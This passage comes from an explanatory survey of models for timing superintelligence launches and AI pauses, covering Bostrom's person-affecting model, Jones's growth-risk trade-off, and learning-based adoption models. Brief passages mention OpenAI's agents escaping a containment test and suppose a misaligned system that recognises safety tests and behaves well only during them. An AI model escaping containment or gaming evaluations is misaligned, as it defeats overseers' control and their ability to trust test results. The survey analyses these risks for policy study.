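Finally, Bostrom allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, even though their life expectancy would be unchanged. He models this with a utility function in which each extra year adds less than the one before, *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where *x* is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of life. He sets γ to 0.26, a typical value from studies in health economics. The table adds these changes one at a time, with safety progress at 10% a year.

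| Model | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic model | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding 3% discounting | At once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding life twice as good | At once | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Adding risk aversion | At once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At this rate of progress, the waits change by only a few years, which supports Bostrom's view that the basic pattern is robust. The risks remaining at launch are also fairly stable, and high. In the last row, with an initial risk of 50%, the launch has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone, or 4.2% if safety progress is 50% a year.

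### Pausing after AGI exists

The model so far assumes that safety research moves at a constant speed. Bostrom expects a speedup, which he calls a "safety windfall", once developers have a system that they could deploy as AGI, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then at 25% a year for one year, at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that. Risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months.

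The next table shows how long to pause after AGI becomes available when the model includes discounting, better lives and risk aversion. Progress is 10% a year before AGI and during the five-year phase. The initial risk is the risk of launching today, so if AGI arrives later, some of that risk has already gone.

| AGI becomes available | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
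| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| In 10 years | At once | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | At once | At once | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Many of these pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because that is when one of the assumed phases ends and research slows down. We therefore can't use the table to estimate how long a real windfall would last. It does show that if a windfall exists, people should usually wait for most of it and then launch.

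If decision-makers can also speed up the work before AGI, doing so is often best. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years and the initial risk is 20%. The best plan is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A law that delays the launch of a finished system could therefore be worthwhile, but a law that slows its development could be harmful.

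This advice depends on two strong assumptions: the windfall, and the claim that all the danger from AI comes at launch, so a finished AGI in a laboratory can't hurt anyone. The escape of OpenAI's agents during a test is evidence against the second assumption. Gan's model includes the danger of keeping a powerful model in use, so it may be more realistic on this point.

Death rates could change during the pause too. In the scenario where AGI exists now and the five-year phase brings 5% progress a year, the best pause at 50% risk is 1.3 years. If medicine without AGI cut the death rate to the level expected after launch, the best pause would lengthen to 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom thinks the world is more likely to become more dangerous around that time, for example if weaker AI spreads the ability to make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled, the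 best pause at 20% risk would shorten from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

### Letting tests decide

People launching a real system would not know how likely it was to kill everyone. In Bostrom's last model, this risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99% when AGI arrives, each equally likely. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the probability that it fails the test equals its current risk.

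Before the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Under Bostrom's assumptions, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to about 24% after a pass and raises it to about 64% after a failure. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, but a series of passes or failures can separate very dangerous systems from fairly safe ones. The best plan is a rule that bases the launch decision on the results so far, instead of a fixed date.

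| Scenario | Average wait, no tests | Average wait, tests | Risk at launch, no tests | Risk at launch, tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI now, 5% progress in the five-year phase | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| AGI now, 10% progress in that phase | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| AGI in 5 years, 10% progress before it and in that phase | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

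Testing raises expected utility in every scenario, but it does not always make the launch safer on average. In the second row, it slightly raises the risk because people launch early when the results are good, which saves more than two years.

Bostrom points out that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers will act on a bad result. It also depends on dangerous systems failing tests in proportion to how dangerous they are. A misaligned system that recognised the tests and behaved well during them would pass repeatedly, and the rule would lead people to launch it early.

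### Old people, young people and the worst off

A single launch date can't suit everyone. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain from an early one. His basic formula shows how large the conflict could be, although he does not use it this way. With an initial risk of 50% and 10% progress, someone with about 10 years left to live should want to wait less than four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years.

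Many ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this would make the best launch date earlier, but he doesn't estimate by how much. Part of the answer depends on whether the worse off are the old, who have fewer years left, or the young, who have lived fewer years so far. He rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment, and only one dose is available, he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim.

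The view most favourable to delay is what Bostrom calls the "full cup", that life beyond about 70 adds little. On this view, long lives after the launch are less valuable, and young people, who have the most to lose, get more weight. Bostrom replies that people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

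### Where authoritarian rule appears

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or push the work into secret projects and less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might improve in the meantime and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent, he suggests, because people could put off a frightening launch each time the date arrived.

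Two of the 14 dangers Bostrom lists concern authoritarian rule directly. An exemption for national security could move AI into the military and make a coup or a concentration of power more likely. Enforcing a pause could also require a strong control apparatus, after which "the future shifts in a more totalitarian direction." Bostrom adds that the danger depends on whether the pause is by one company, a national moratorium or an international ban.

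Bostrom's equations include none of this. Their inputs are death rates, discounting, quality of life, risk aversion, AI risk and the speed of safety progress. In the model, a launch either kills everyone or gives those still alive long, good lives, and no input represents who governs them. The tables therefore show the best length for a pause that has no political side effects. Bostrom acknowledges this gap and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

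Bostrom's model leaves out the risk of tyranny during a pause, but it can be extended in the same way as Binder's. The extension adds the yearly hazard of tyranny to *m*₀ and again treats life under tyranny as worth nothing. With 10% progress and a 50% initial risk, a hazard of 1% a year shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 6.8. With a 20% initial risk, any hazard above about 0.2% a year removes the case for a pause. In the extended Binder model, the limit at the same initial risk was a total hazard of 2.6%. It takes less hazard to rule out a pause in the person-affecting model because the pause had so little to gain even without the risk of tyranny.

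As in Binder's model, a fixed chance of tyranny after the launch hardly changes the best date if life under tyranny is worth nothing, but it could change the date a great deal if such a life is worse than death. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, argued that he had left out the possibility that powerful people align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In that case the 1,400 years of life would make the outcome worse, because medicine that prevents death would also prolong the suffering.

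### Objections and replies

Most critics object to what the model counts. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. He said they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, which could be part of a more complicated view, and was not endorsing it as a whole. He added that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

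The point about parents and children is reasonable, but it covers only relatives who are already alive. Many people also care whether there will be any grandchildren. A person-affecting view could include this preference because existing people hold it, but Bostrom's equations leave it out.

Another critic in the same discussion compared the view to asking what people should do if they don't want to die and don't mind killing others. The critic argued that earlier generations would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality if they had reasoned this way. Bostrom answered elsewhere in the thread that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might exist in the distant future. The critic accepted that they care less about future people, but said this is very different from indifference to human extinction.

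Another commenter asked readers to compare a 97% chance that everyone dies with a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% very long lives. The first model treats the two as equal. Most people would find the second horrifying, though it would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. The commenter answered that launching can also be optimal at high risk under the later models. For example, with a 50% initial risk and 5% progress a year, the basic timing formula makes it optimal to launch when the risk is still 32%.

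The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, and he doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Kulveit had raised a similar objection to Bostrom's comparison with surgery, since a patient normally decides whether to have an operation. Bostrom replied that a patient can still use an analysis of the risks, whoever makes the final decision. His reply leaves open who should be allowed to act on the analysis, which is a difficult question because a date that suits an 80-year-old could impose a large and unwanted risk on a child.

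Häggström and Kulveit both expect people to use Bostrom's paper to support faster AI development while Bostrom points to his disclaimers. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Häggström says the prospect of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares, and points out that launching immediately is sometimes the best choice in its model even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. In the paper's tables, this happens only when safety research makes no progress and there is no discounting, so it is unrepresentative of the results as a whole. His objection is stronger against the more ordinary cases, in which launching at the best time still has about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

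Several LessWrong commenters complained that the main results ignore other ways to save people alive today, such as better medicine or preserving their brains until someone can revive them. The paper calculates what would happen if death rates fell, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that few people choose preservation.

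One commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. In the example with a 50% initial risk and 10% progress, this would lengthen the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 (the numbers are not the commenter's). The chance that the launch kills everyone would fall from 18.6% to 6.3%, and life expectancy would fall from about 910 years to 820. Even a modest concern for people not yet born would therefore justify a much longer pause, provided the pause did not create the political dangers on Bostrom's list.

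## Models that count economic growth and future generations

Bostrom's timing model counts only people who are alive now, so every year of delay means a great many lives lost. If future generations count too, the same delay loses only a tiny fraction of what is at stake. Economists have also modelled how AI might affect living standards, and their results depend mostly on how much people gain from becoming far richer.

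### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* with an argument against delaying technology. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. A utilitarian who wants to maximize total wellbeing therefore seems to have a strong reason to speed up technology.

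Bostrom concludes that such a utilitarian should put safety first instead, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

The 10-million-year figure assumes that a year of life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and that civilisation survives the wait. Small departures from either assumption shrink it greatly. For example, if people discount the future by 0.1% a year, or if other disasters have a 0.1% yearly chance of destroying civilisation, a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a delay of only about ten years. At a discount rate of 3%, it justifies about four months. Bostrom says his conclusion can still accommodate some discounting.

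In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) identifies other weak assumptions in the argument. It requires that doubling resources always doubles their value, that replacing everyone alive with different people would be no loss, and that the civilisation that emerges after the delay would be as good as the one we would have built without it. Barnett especially doubts the last assumption, because human values would probably change over a million years. Anyone who worries about AI with the wrong values should worry about that change too.

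Bostrom's definition of existential risk, like Ord's, includes the worst kinds of lasting tyranny. So although his argument makes the length of a delay almost irrelevant, it still matters who enforces the delay.

### Shapira's case for a pause

Liron Shapira, who argues for pausing AI, applied similar reasoning to a choice between getting superintelligence by 2034 and getting it in 2100. He measured value in dollars and assigned zero to a future in which AI never surpasses human intelligence.

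| | By 2034 | In 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that it goes well | 50% | 70% |
| Value if it goes well | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ − 10²⁴ |
| Value if it goes badly | −10¹⁸ | −10¹⁸ |
| **Expected value** | **5 × 10²⁵** | **7 × 10²⁵** |

The figure of 10²⁶ is the combined GDP of a trillion Earths like today's. The loss of 10¹⁸ represents a trillion future lives at $1 million each. Shapira subtracts 10²⁴ from the value of the later success to account for the deaths and suffering during the extra 66 years. His own estimate for 2034 is much lower than 50%, but he chose numbers he hoped optimists would accept.

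The delay reduces the value of success by only 1%, so it breaks even if it raises the chance of success by about half a percentage point. Shapira assumes an increase of 20 points. His conclusion would therefore hold under almost any change to the dollar values, but it depends on the claim that decades of extra research would help.

One commenter objected that civilisation might collapse permanently if it never built superintelligence. Shapira replied that he expects the world to keep improving until 2100 and that including other disasters probably wouldn't change the answer. He doesn't check this, but his numbers imply that delay remains the better choice unless the chance of losing the future before 2100 exceeds about 28%, or roughly 0.5% a year. That chance must include the risk that the pause creates a lasting tyranny, which Shapira leaves out.

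The same commenter also argued that a future run by misaligned AI would not be worthless, because the AI systems' own lives might have some value. Shapira accepted that someone who thinks such a future is good could favour rushing. But with Shapira's probabilities, rushing is the better choice only if that future is at least about 95% as good as success.

### Growth against a yearly risk of extinction

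Shapira assumes that a good outcome is astronomically valuable. The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, instead derives that value from how much people benefit from higher consumption. In the simplest model in his 2023 working paper, society chooses how many years, *T*, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a growth rate *G* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors then keep the same consumption forever.

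If *u*(*c*) is the yearly benefit a person gets from consumption *c*, expected welfare is proportional to

exp(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* = *c*₀·exp(*GT*)

One more year of AI adds growth worth *G* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the benefit of one extra unit of consumption. It also brings an expected loss of *δ* × *u*(*c*). Society should therefore keep going as long as

***u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)) < *G*/*δ***

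The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less and staying alive matters more, so the value of a year of life rises. Society stops when that value reaches *G*/*δ*.

Jones sets growth at 10% a year and tries risks of 1% and 2%, which he says are made up. At 1%, *G*/*δ* is 10, so AI should run until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

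| *γ* | Years of AI | Increase in consumption | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, no matter how rich people are. If *γ* is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and rich people are already close to it. If the yearly risk is 2%, *G*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all.

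Poorer people have more to gain. With *γ* at 2, Jones's formula implies that someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and so would want to run the AI even at a 2% risk. Modeling a single decision for the whole world therefore doesn't show the conflict between rich and poor, just as Bostrom's model doesn't show the one between young and old.

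The number of people and the discount rate both cancel out of this model, so counting future generations doesn't change its result. Both factors matter in Jones's richer model, where society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adopting it carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10% or brings infinite consumption immediately.

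| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger risk because longevity and extinction risk are both about whether people are alive, or "in the same units," as Jones puts it. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year on top of a 1% annual death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. This alone makes the future a third more valuable, enough to justify a 25% risk of losing it.

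Giving more weight to the future lowers the tolerable risk if AI only increases consumption, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if longevity doesn't change, and raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate.

This second result seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean faster population growth forever. He also gives an example with a constant number of births, in which doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population and justifies a 50% risk. If resources limited how many people could live at once, as they do in Bostrom's supercluster, longer lives would mean fewer births rather than a larger population. The impersonal case for taking a large risk would then disappear, although people alive now would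 still benefit.

Jones's model leaves out safety research, and he notes that waiting may be best while research can still lower the risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. In the model, everyone who survives shares in the growth, so there is no authoritarian outcome.

### Adding a pause

Tom Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding safety progress during a pause and 2% growth without AI. The growth without AI makes the gamble less attractive. With 10% growth under AI, a 1% yearly risk and nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal period for running AI falls from 37 years to 15. With *γ* at 2 or 3, society should no longer use AI at all.

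Houlden then supposes that AI brings 30% growth and that a six-month pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The effect on welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The pause helps only if people gain a lot from extra wealth and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. In the other cases, losing half a year of rapid growth lowers welfare more than the added safety raises it.

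When society can choose the length of the pause, Houlden's results include pauses of 5 and 13 years. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year, a 5-year pause reduces it to 0.6% and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. His original table often favoured no pause, but in August 2025 he announced that the code had found local instead of global optima. In the corrected version, pausing is worthwhile in more cases. With *γ* at 2, a 2% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, the best pause is about 14 years and raises welfare by about 1% compared with starting at once (this calculation is not Houlden's).

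### Spending money instead of time

A government can also pay for more safety research without delaying AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares AI risk to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to that disease, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per head.

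In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If only people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Adding one future generation the size of the present population raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

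Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of runs and zero in a third, because in those runs the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) worried that a sudden increase in funding could do more harm than good, since people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. Jones's simulations allow for useless spending but not harmful spending. His result still matters for the dispute about delay, because it shows that people who care only about those now alive have strong reasons to pay for safety. They object to delay because people die in the meantime,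 but safety research can be funded without delaying AI.

### When faster growth is safer

Jones treats a world without AI as safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this is a mistake if dangerous technologies already exist. A world that stopped developing new technology today would still have nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Even a constant hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years, and the chance approaches certainty over longer periods. Humanity can survive in the long run only if the hazard eventually drops towards zero.

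They distinguish state risk, which comes from living with a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. Suppose the world doubles its speed, so it spends half as long at each level:

- If the yearly risk stays the same, the total risk at each level halves. This is pure state risk.
- If the yearly risk doubles, the total does not change. Each new technology is equally dangerous whenever it arrives.
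- If the yearly risk quadruples, the total doubles, because doing several dangerous things at once is worse than doing them in turn.

Growth can also lower state risk by making people richer. As in Jones's model, richer people value safety more and extra consumption less, so they give up more consumption to reduce danger. The hazard then rises before it falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. It falls fast enough for long-run survival only if *γ* is above 1. In the paper's simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

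In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), very fast growth can raise transition risk, but some growth is still safest as long as any state risk remains.

This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a weaker one against delaying AGI. The main result applies when every technology that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that it may be better to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. In one of their examples, safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast other technology advances. Speeding up the other technology can then reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. A pause in which alignment research continues resembles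 this example. The danger from launching a misaligned superintelligence is also mostly transition risk, so rushing the launch would not avoid it.

The model's optimistic conclusion depends on sensible policy. In a 2019 discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, no matter how rich they are. If so, wealth alone won't reduce the hazard.

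### A pause that never ends

If stagnation is dangerous in the long run, a pause that became permanent would itself be a bad outcome. In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an "indefinite" pause, meaning restrictions with no fixed end date that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He describes three ways it could happen. Governments could ban AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause, partly because stockpiled chips would make ending it look more dangerous every year. Or they could regulate so strictly that building AI was legal but impractical, which is roughly what happened to new nuclear plants in the United States.

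Barnett also argues that a long pause would probably require a global police state, since controls would have to tighten as computing got cheaper. He estimates that even a ban that made chips about ten times more expensive might delay AI by only about a decade. The agreement would also be hard to enforce, because a country that broke it could become immensely rich, and governments can't even stop one another from acting as tax havens. He adds that the damage could outlast the pause, citing the fact that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

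Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence fell far short of showing one was. Part of his reason was that GPT-4 had a good grasp of ordinary morality. The escape of OpenAI's agents has since weakened this reason.

One commenter replied that global totalitarianism is extremely unlikely because countries would give up the pause first, and that most of the benefit of campaigning for a pause comes from shorter pauses. Barnett answered that about 26% of people already live in closed autocracies. His case has some tension, since the harder a pause is to enforce, the less likely it is to last forever. Another commenter wanted permanent restrictions only on systems that nobody could show to be safe, and wanted research to continue. Barnett had no objection to good permanent rules, but said that a moratorium normally means not building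 the technology at all.

His 10% to 50% can't go straight into the decision tree. It is not conditional on a particular law, and it includes pauses that end after a few decades. But we can calculate how large a risk of a permanent pause a policy can bear. Let *n* be the probability that regulation prevents AGI forever, and *s* the value of that future, where success is worth 1 and extinction 0. In the original worked example, regulation had an expected value of 0.659, compared with 0.630 without it. Its value is now

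***ns* + (1 − *n*) × 0.659**

Each model above implies a value for *s*. In Jones's richer model, *s* is 1 minus the highest tolerable extinction risk, because at that risk adopting AI is exactly as good as never having it. None of the sources makes this comparison.

| View | Value of never building AGI (*s*) | Highest *n* at which regulation breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonal (*Astronomical Waste*, Shapira) | About 0 | 4.4% |
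| Person-affecting, Bostrom's basic model | 0.03 | 4.6% |
| The same, with 3% discounting | 0.56 | 29% |
| Jones, *γ* = 1.01, 10% growth and death rate halved | 0.43 | 12.5% |
| Jones, *γ* = 2, 10% growth and death rate halved | 0.71 | No limit |

People who care about the distant future and people who care only about those now alive can therefore both find a permanent pause almost as bad as extinction. But when *γ* is 2 in Jones's model, a permanent ban is better than either of the original options, because life without AI is already fairly good and the example's 30% risk of catastrophe is too high.

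The two groups disagree about a very long but temporary pause. On an impersonal view, a 100-year pause does little harm beyond the chance of another disaster in the meantime, which is about 10% if the risk is 0.1% a year. On a person-affecting view, the pause is nearly as bad as a permanent ban, because almost everyone alive today would die before it ended.

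## Regulation when harms are learned over time

Apart from Bostrom's model of safety tests, the models so far assume that decision-makers' beliefs about AI stay the same, whereas a real regulator would learn more each year. Learning affects the case for delay because a government that waits can still allow a technology later, but it may be unable to undo the harm from one it allowed too soon.

### The value of keeping a choice open

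The value of keeping a choice open is the expected gain from being able to act on information that arrives later. Making an irreversible choice means losing this value.

The numbers in this example are invented. A society can use a new AI technology in two periods, and each period of use brings a benefit of 10. There is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful and also does damage of 40 in each period of use. The expected value of using it is therefore 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 per period. If the society will never learn more about whether the technology is harmful, it should start at once, for an expected total gain of 4.

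Now suppose that researchers will find out by the second period whether the technology is harmful, and that anyone who starts using it can't stop. Starting at once is still worth 4. Waiting brings nothing in the first period and an 80% chance of gaining 10 in the second, so it is worth 8. Without the research, waiting would have been worth only 2, so the value of keeping the choice open is 6. This is more than the 2 the society loses by waiting.

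If people could stop using the technology, starting immediately would be worth 2 + 8, or 10, and there would be no reason to wait. The case for delay therefore depends on how hard a mistake is to undo. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue, without a formal model, that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep options open.

### Why slow adoption can be best

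Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector, such as education or banking, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back, in which case it suffers damage proportional to how powerful the technology has become.

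Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster. As years pass without one, people become more confident that there won't be. A sector should switch when

***N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]**

- *O* and *N* are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, which grow at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ.
- *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, and *λ* is its yearly rate of arrival if one is coming.
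- *η* is the probability that the sector can't switch back.
- *d* is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of *N*.
- *ρ* is the discount rate.

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching, and the right side is the yearly chance that a disaster traps it, multiplied by everything it would then lose.

In their example, *μ* starts at 20%, a disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive, and half of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times output. The discount rate is 4% and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The table, calculated from their formula, shows how many sectors should have switched if no disaster has happened.

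| Years | Chance of a future disaster | Sectors using the new technology if it grows by 2.6% a year | If it grows by 3.8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The start is slow partly because the new technology is no better than the old one in year zero, so waiting loses nothing at first. But at the lower growth rate, a 20% head start would bring full adoption forward only from about year 43 to year 35 (this calculation is not from the paper).

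When damage is large, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that its possible damage also grows faster. The other is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. This second effect is strong in the example because 3.8% is close to the discount rate. A permanent loss that grows at 3.8% a year counts as much as 500 years of today's loss, compared with 71 years at 2.6%. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt it faster. The model doesn't work for growth above the discount rate, such as the 10% a year in Jones's examples.

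Firms adopt new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it does. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that bear the square root of the social damage, so a firm whose technology does damage of 4 bears 2. With 2.6% growth, 92% of sectors would have switched after 30 years, although the best share at that point is 29%. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would be among the first to use it.

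A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but the regulator would need to know a lot about the damage in each one. A single tax for all sectors slows adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt. The regulator could also bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has a longer safety record, and let the others choose whether to use it. These policies delay the use of AI but not its development, because the technology in this model improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it.

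### Harms that appear only in use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) disputes the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. He calls this "lab learning". He thinks that people discover some harms only by using AI, so a delay would also postpone the evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

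Lab tests work well for medicines and building materials but are less reliable when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives the examples of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. A trial of AI in schools might show that it makes cheating easier and demotivates students, but miss the benefits of personal tutoring that appear over several years.

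Gans's model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted. With full adoption, society is certain to find out, and with no adoption it learns nothing. The table applies his model to the earlier example, with a benefit of 10, damage of 40 and no discounting. It assumes that lab research always detects harm by the second period. (The figures come from his payoff equations, because the January 2024 version prints some of the thresholds incorrectly.)

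| How society learns | Can it stop using AI? | Share to adopt now if the chance of harm is 20% | Highest chance of harm at which to adopt any AI now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It doesn't | Yes or no | All | 25% |
| Lab research | Yes | All | 25% |
| Lab research | No | None | 14% |
| Use | Yes | All | 40% |
| Use | No | Two thirds | 29% |

When people learn from using AI and can stop, adopting it is worthwhile even if they expect a loss at first. At a 40% chance of harm, the expected loss in the first period is 6, which equals the expected gain from knowing in the second period whether to continue. When they can't stop, some early use is still worthwhile for the evidence it provides, but full adoption would leave no way to act on that evidence.

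Preparing for harm also affects how fast AI should be adopted. If people learn about harms by using AI and can stop using it, better defences against misinformation or cyberattacks reduce the need to adopt it early to find out how harmful it is. If they learn in the lab and can't stop using AI once they adopt it, the same defences favour more early adoption by making it less risky. Gans also recommends funding several different approaches to building AI, so that there is an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful. Military needs shaped the choice of nuclear reactor designs, for example, and other designs might have been safer.

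Gans writes about harms such as job losses and misinformation, and treats AGI as a separate concern. His argument for early use applies poorly to a misalignment catastrophe, because people could not act on what they learned from it. It applies better to smaller failures that give warning of a catastrophe. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends running small experiments while damage can still be limited, instead of pausing. For powerful AI, this approach depends on keeping experiments small, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a test meant to contain them.

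### Rules that work under many beliefs

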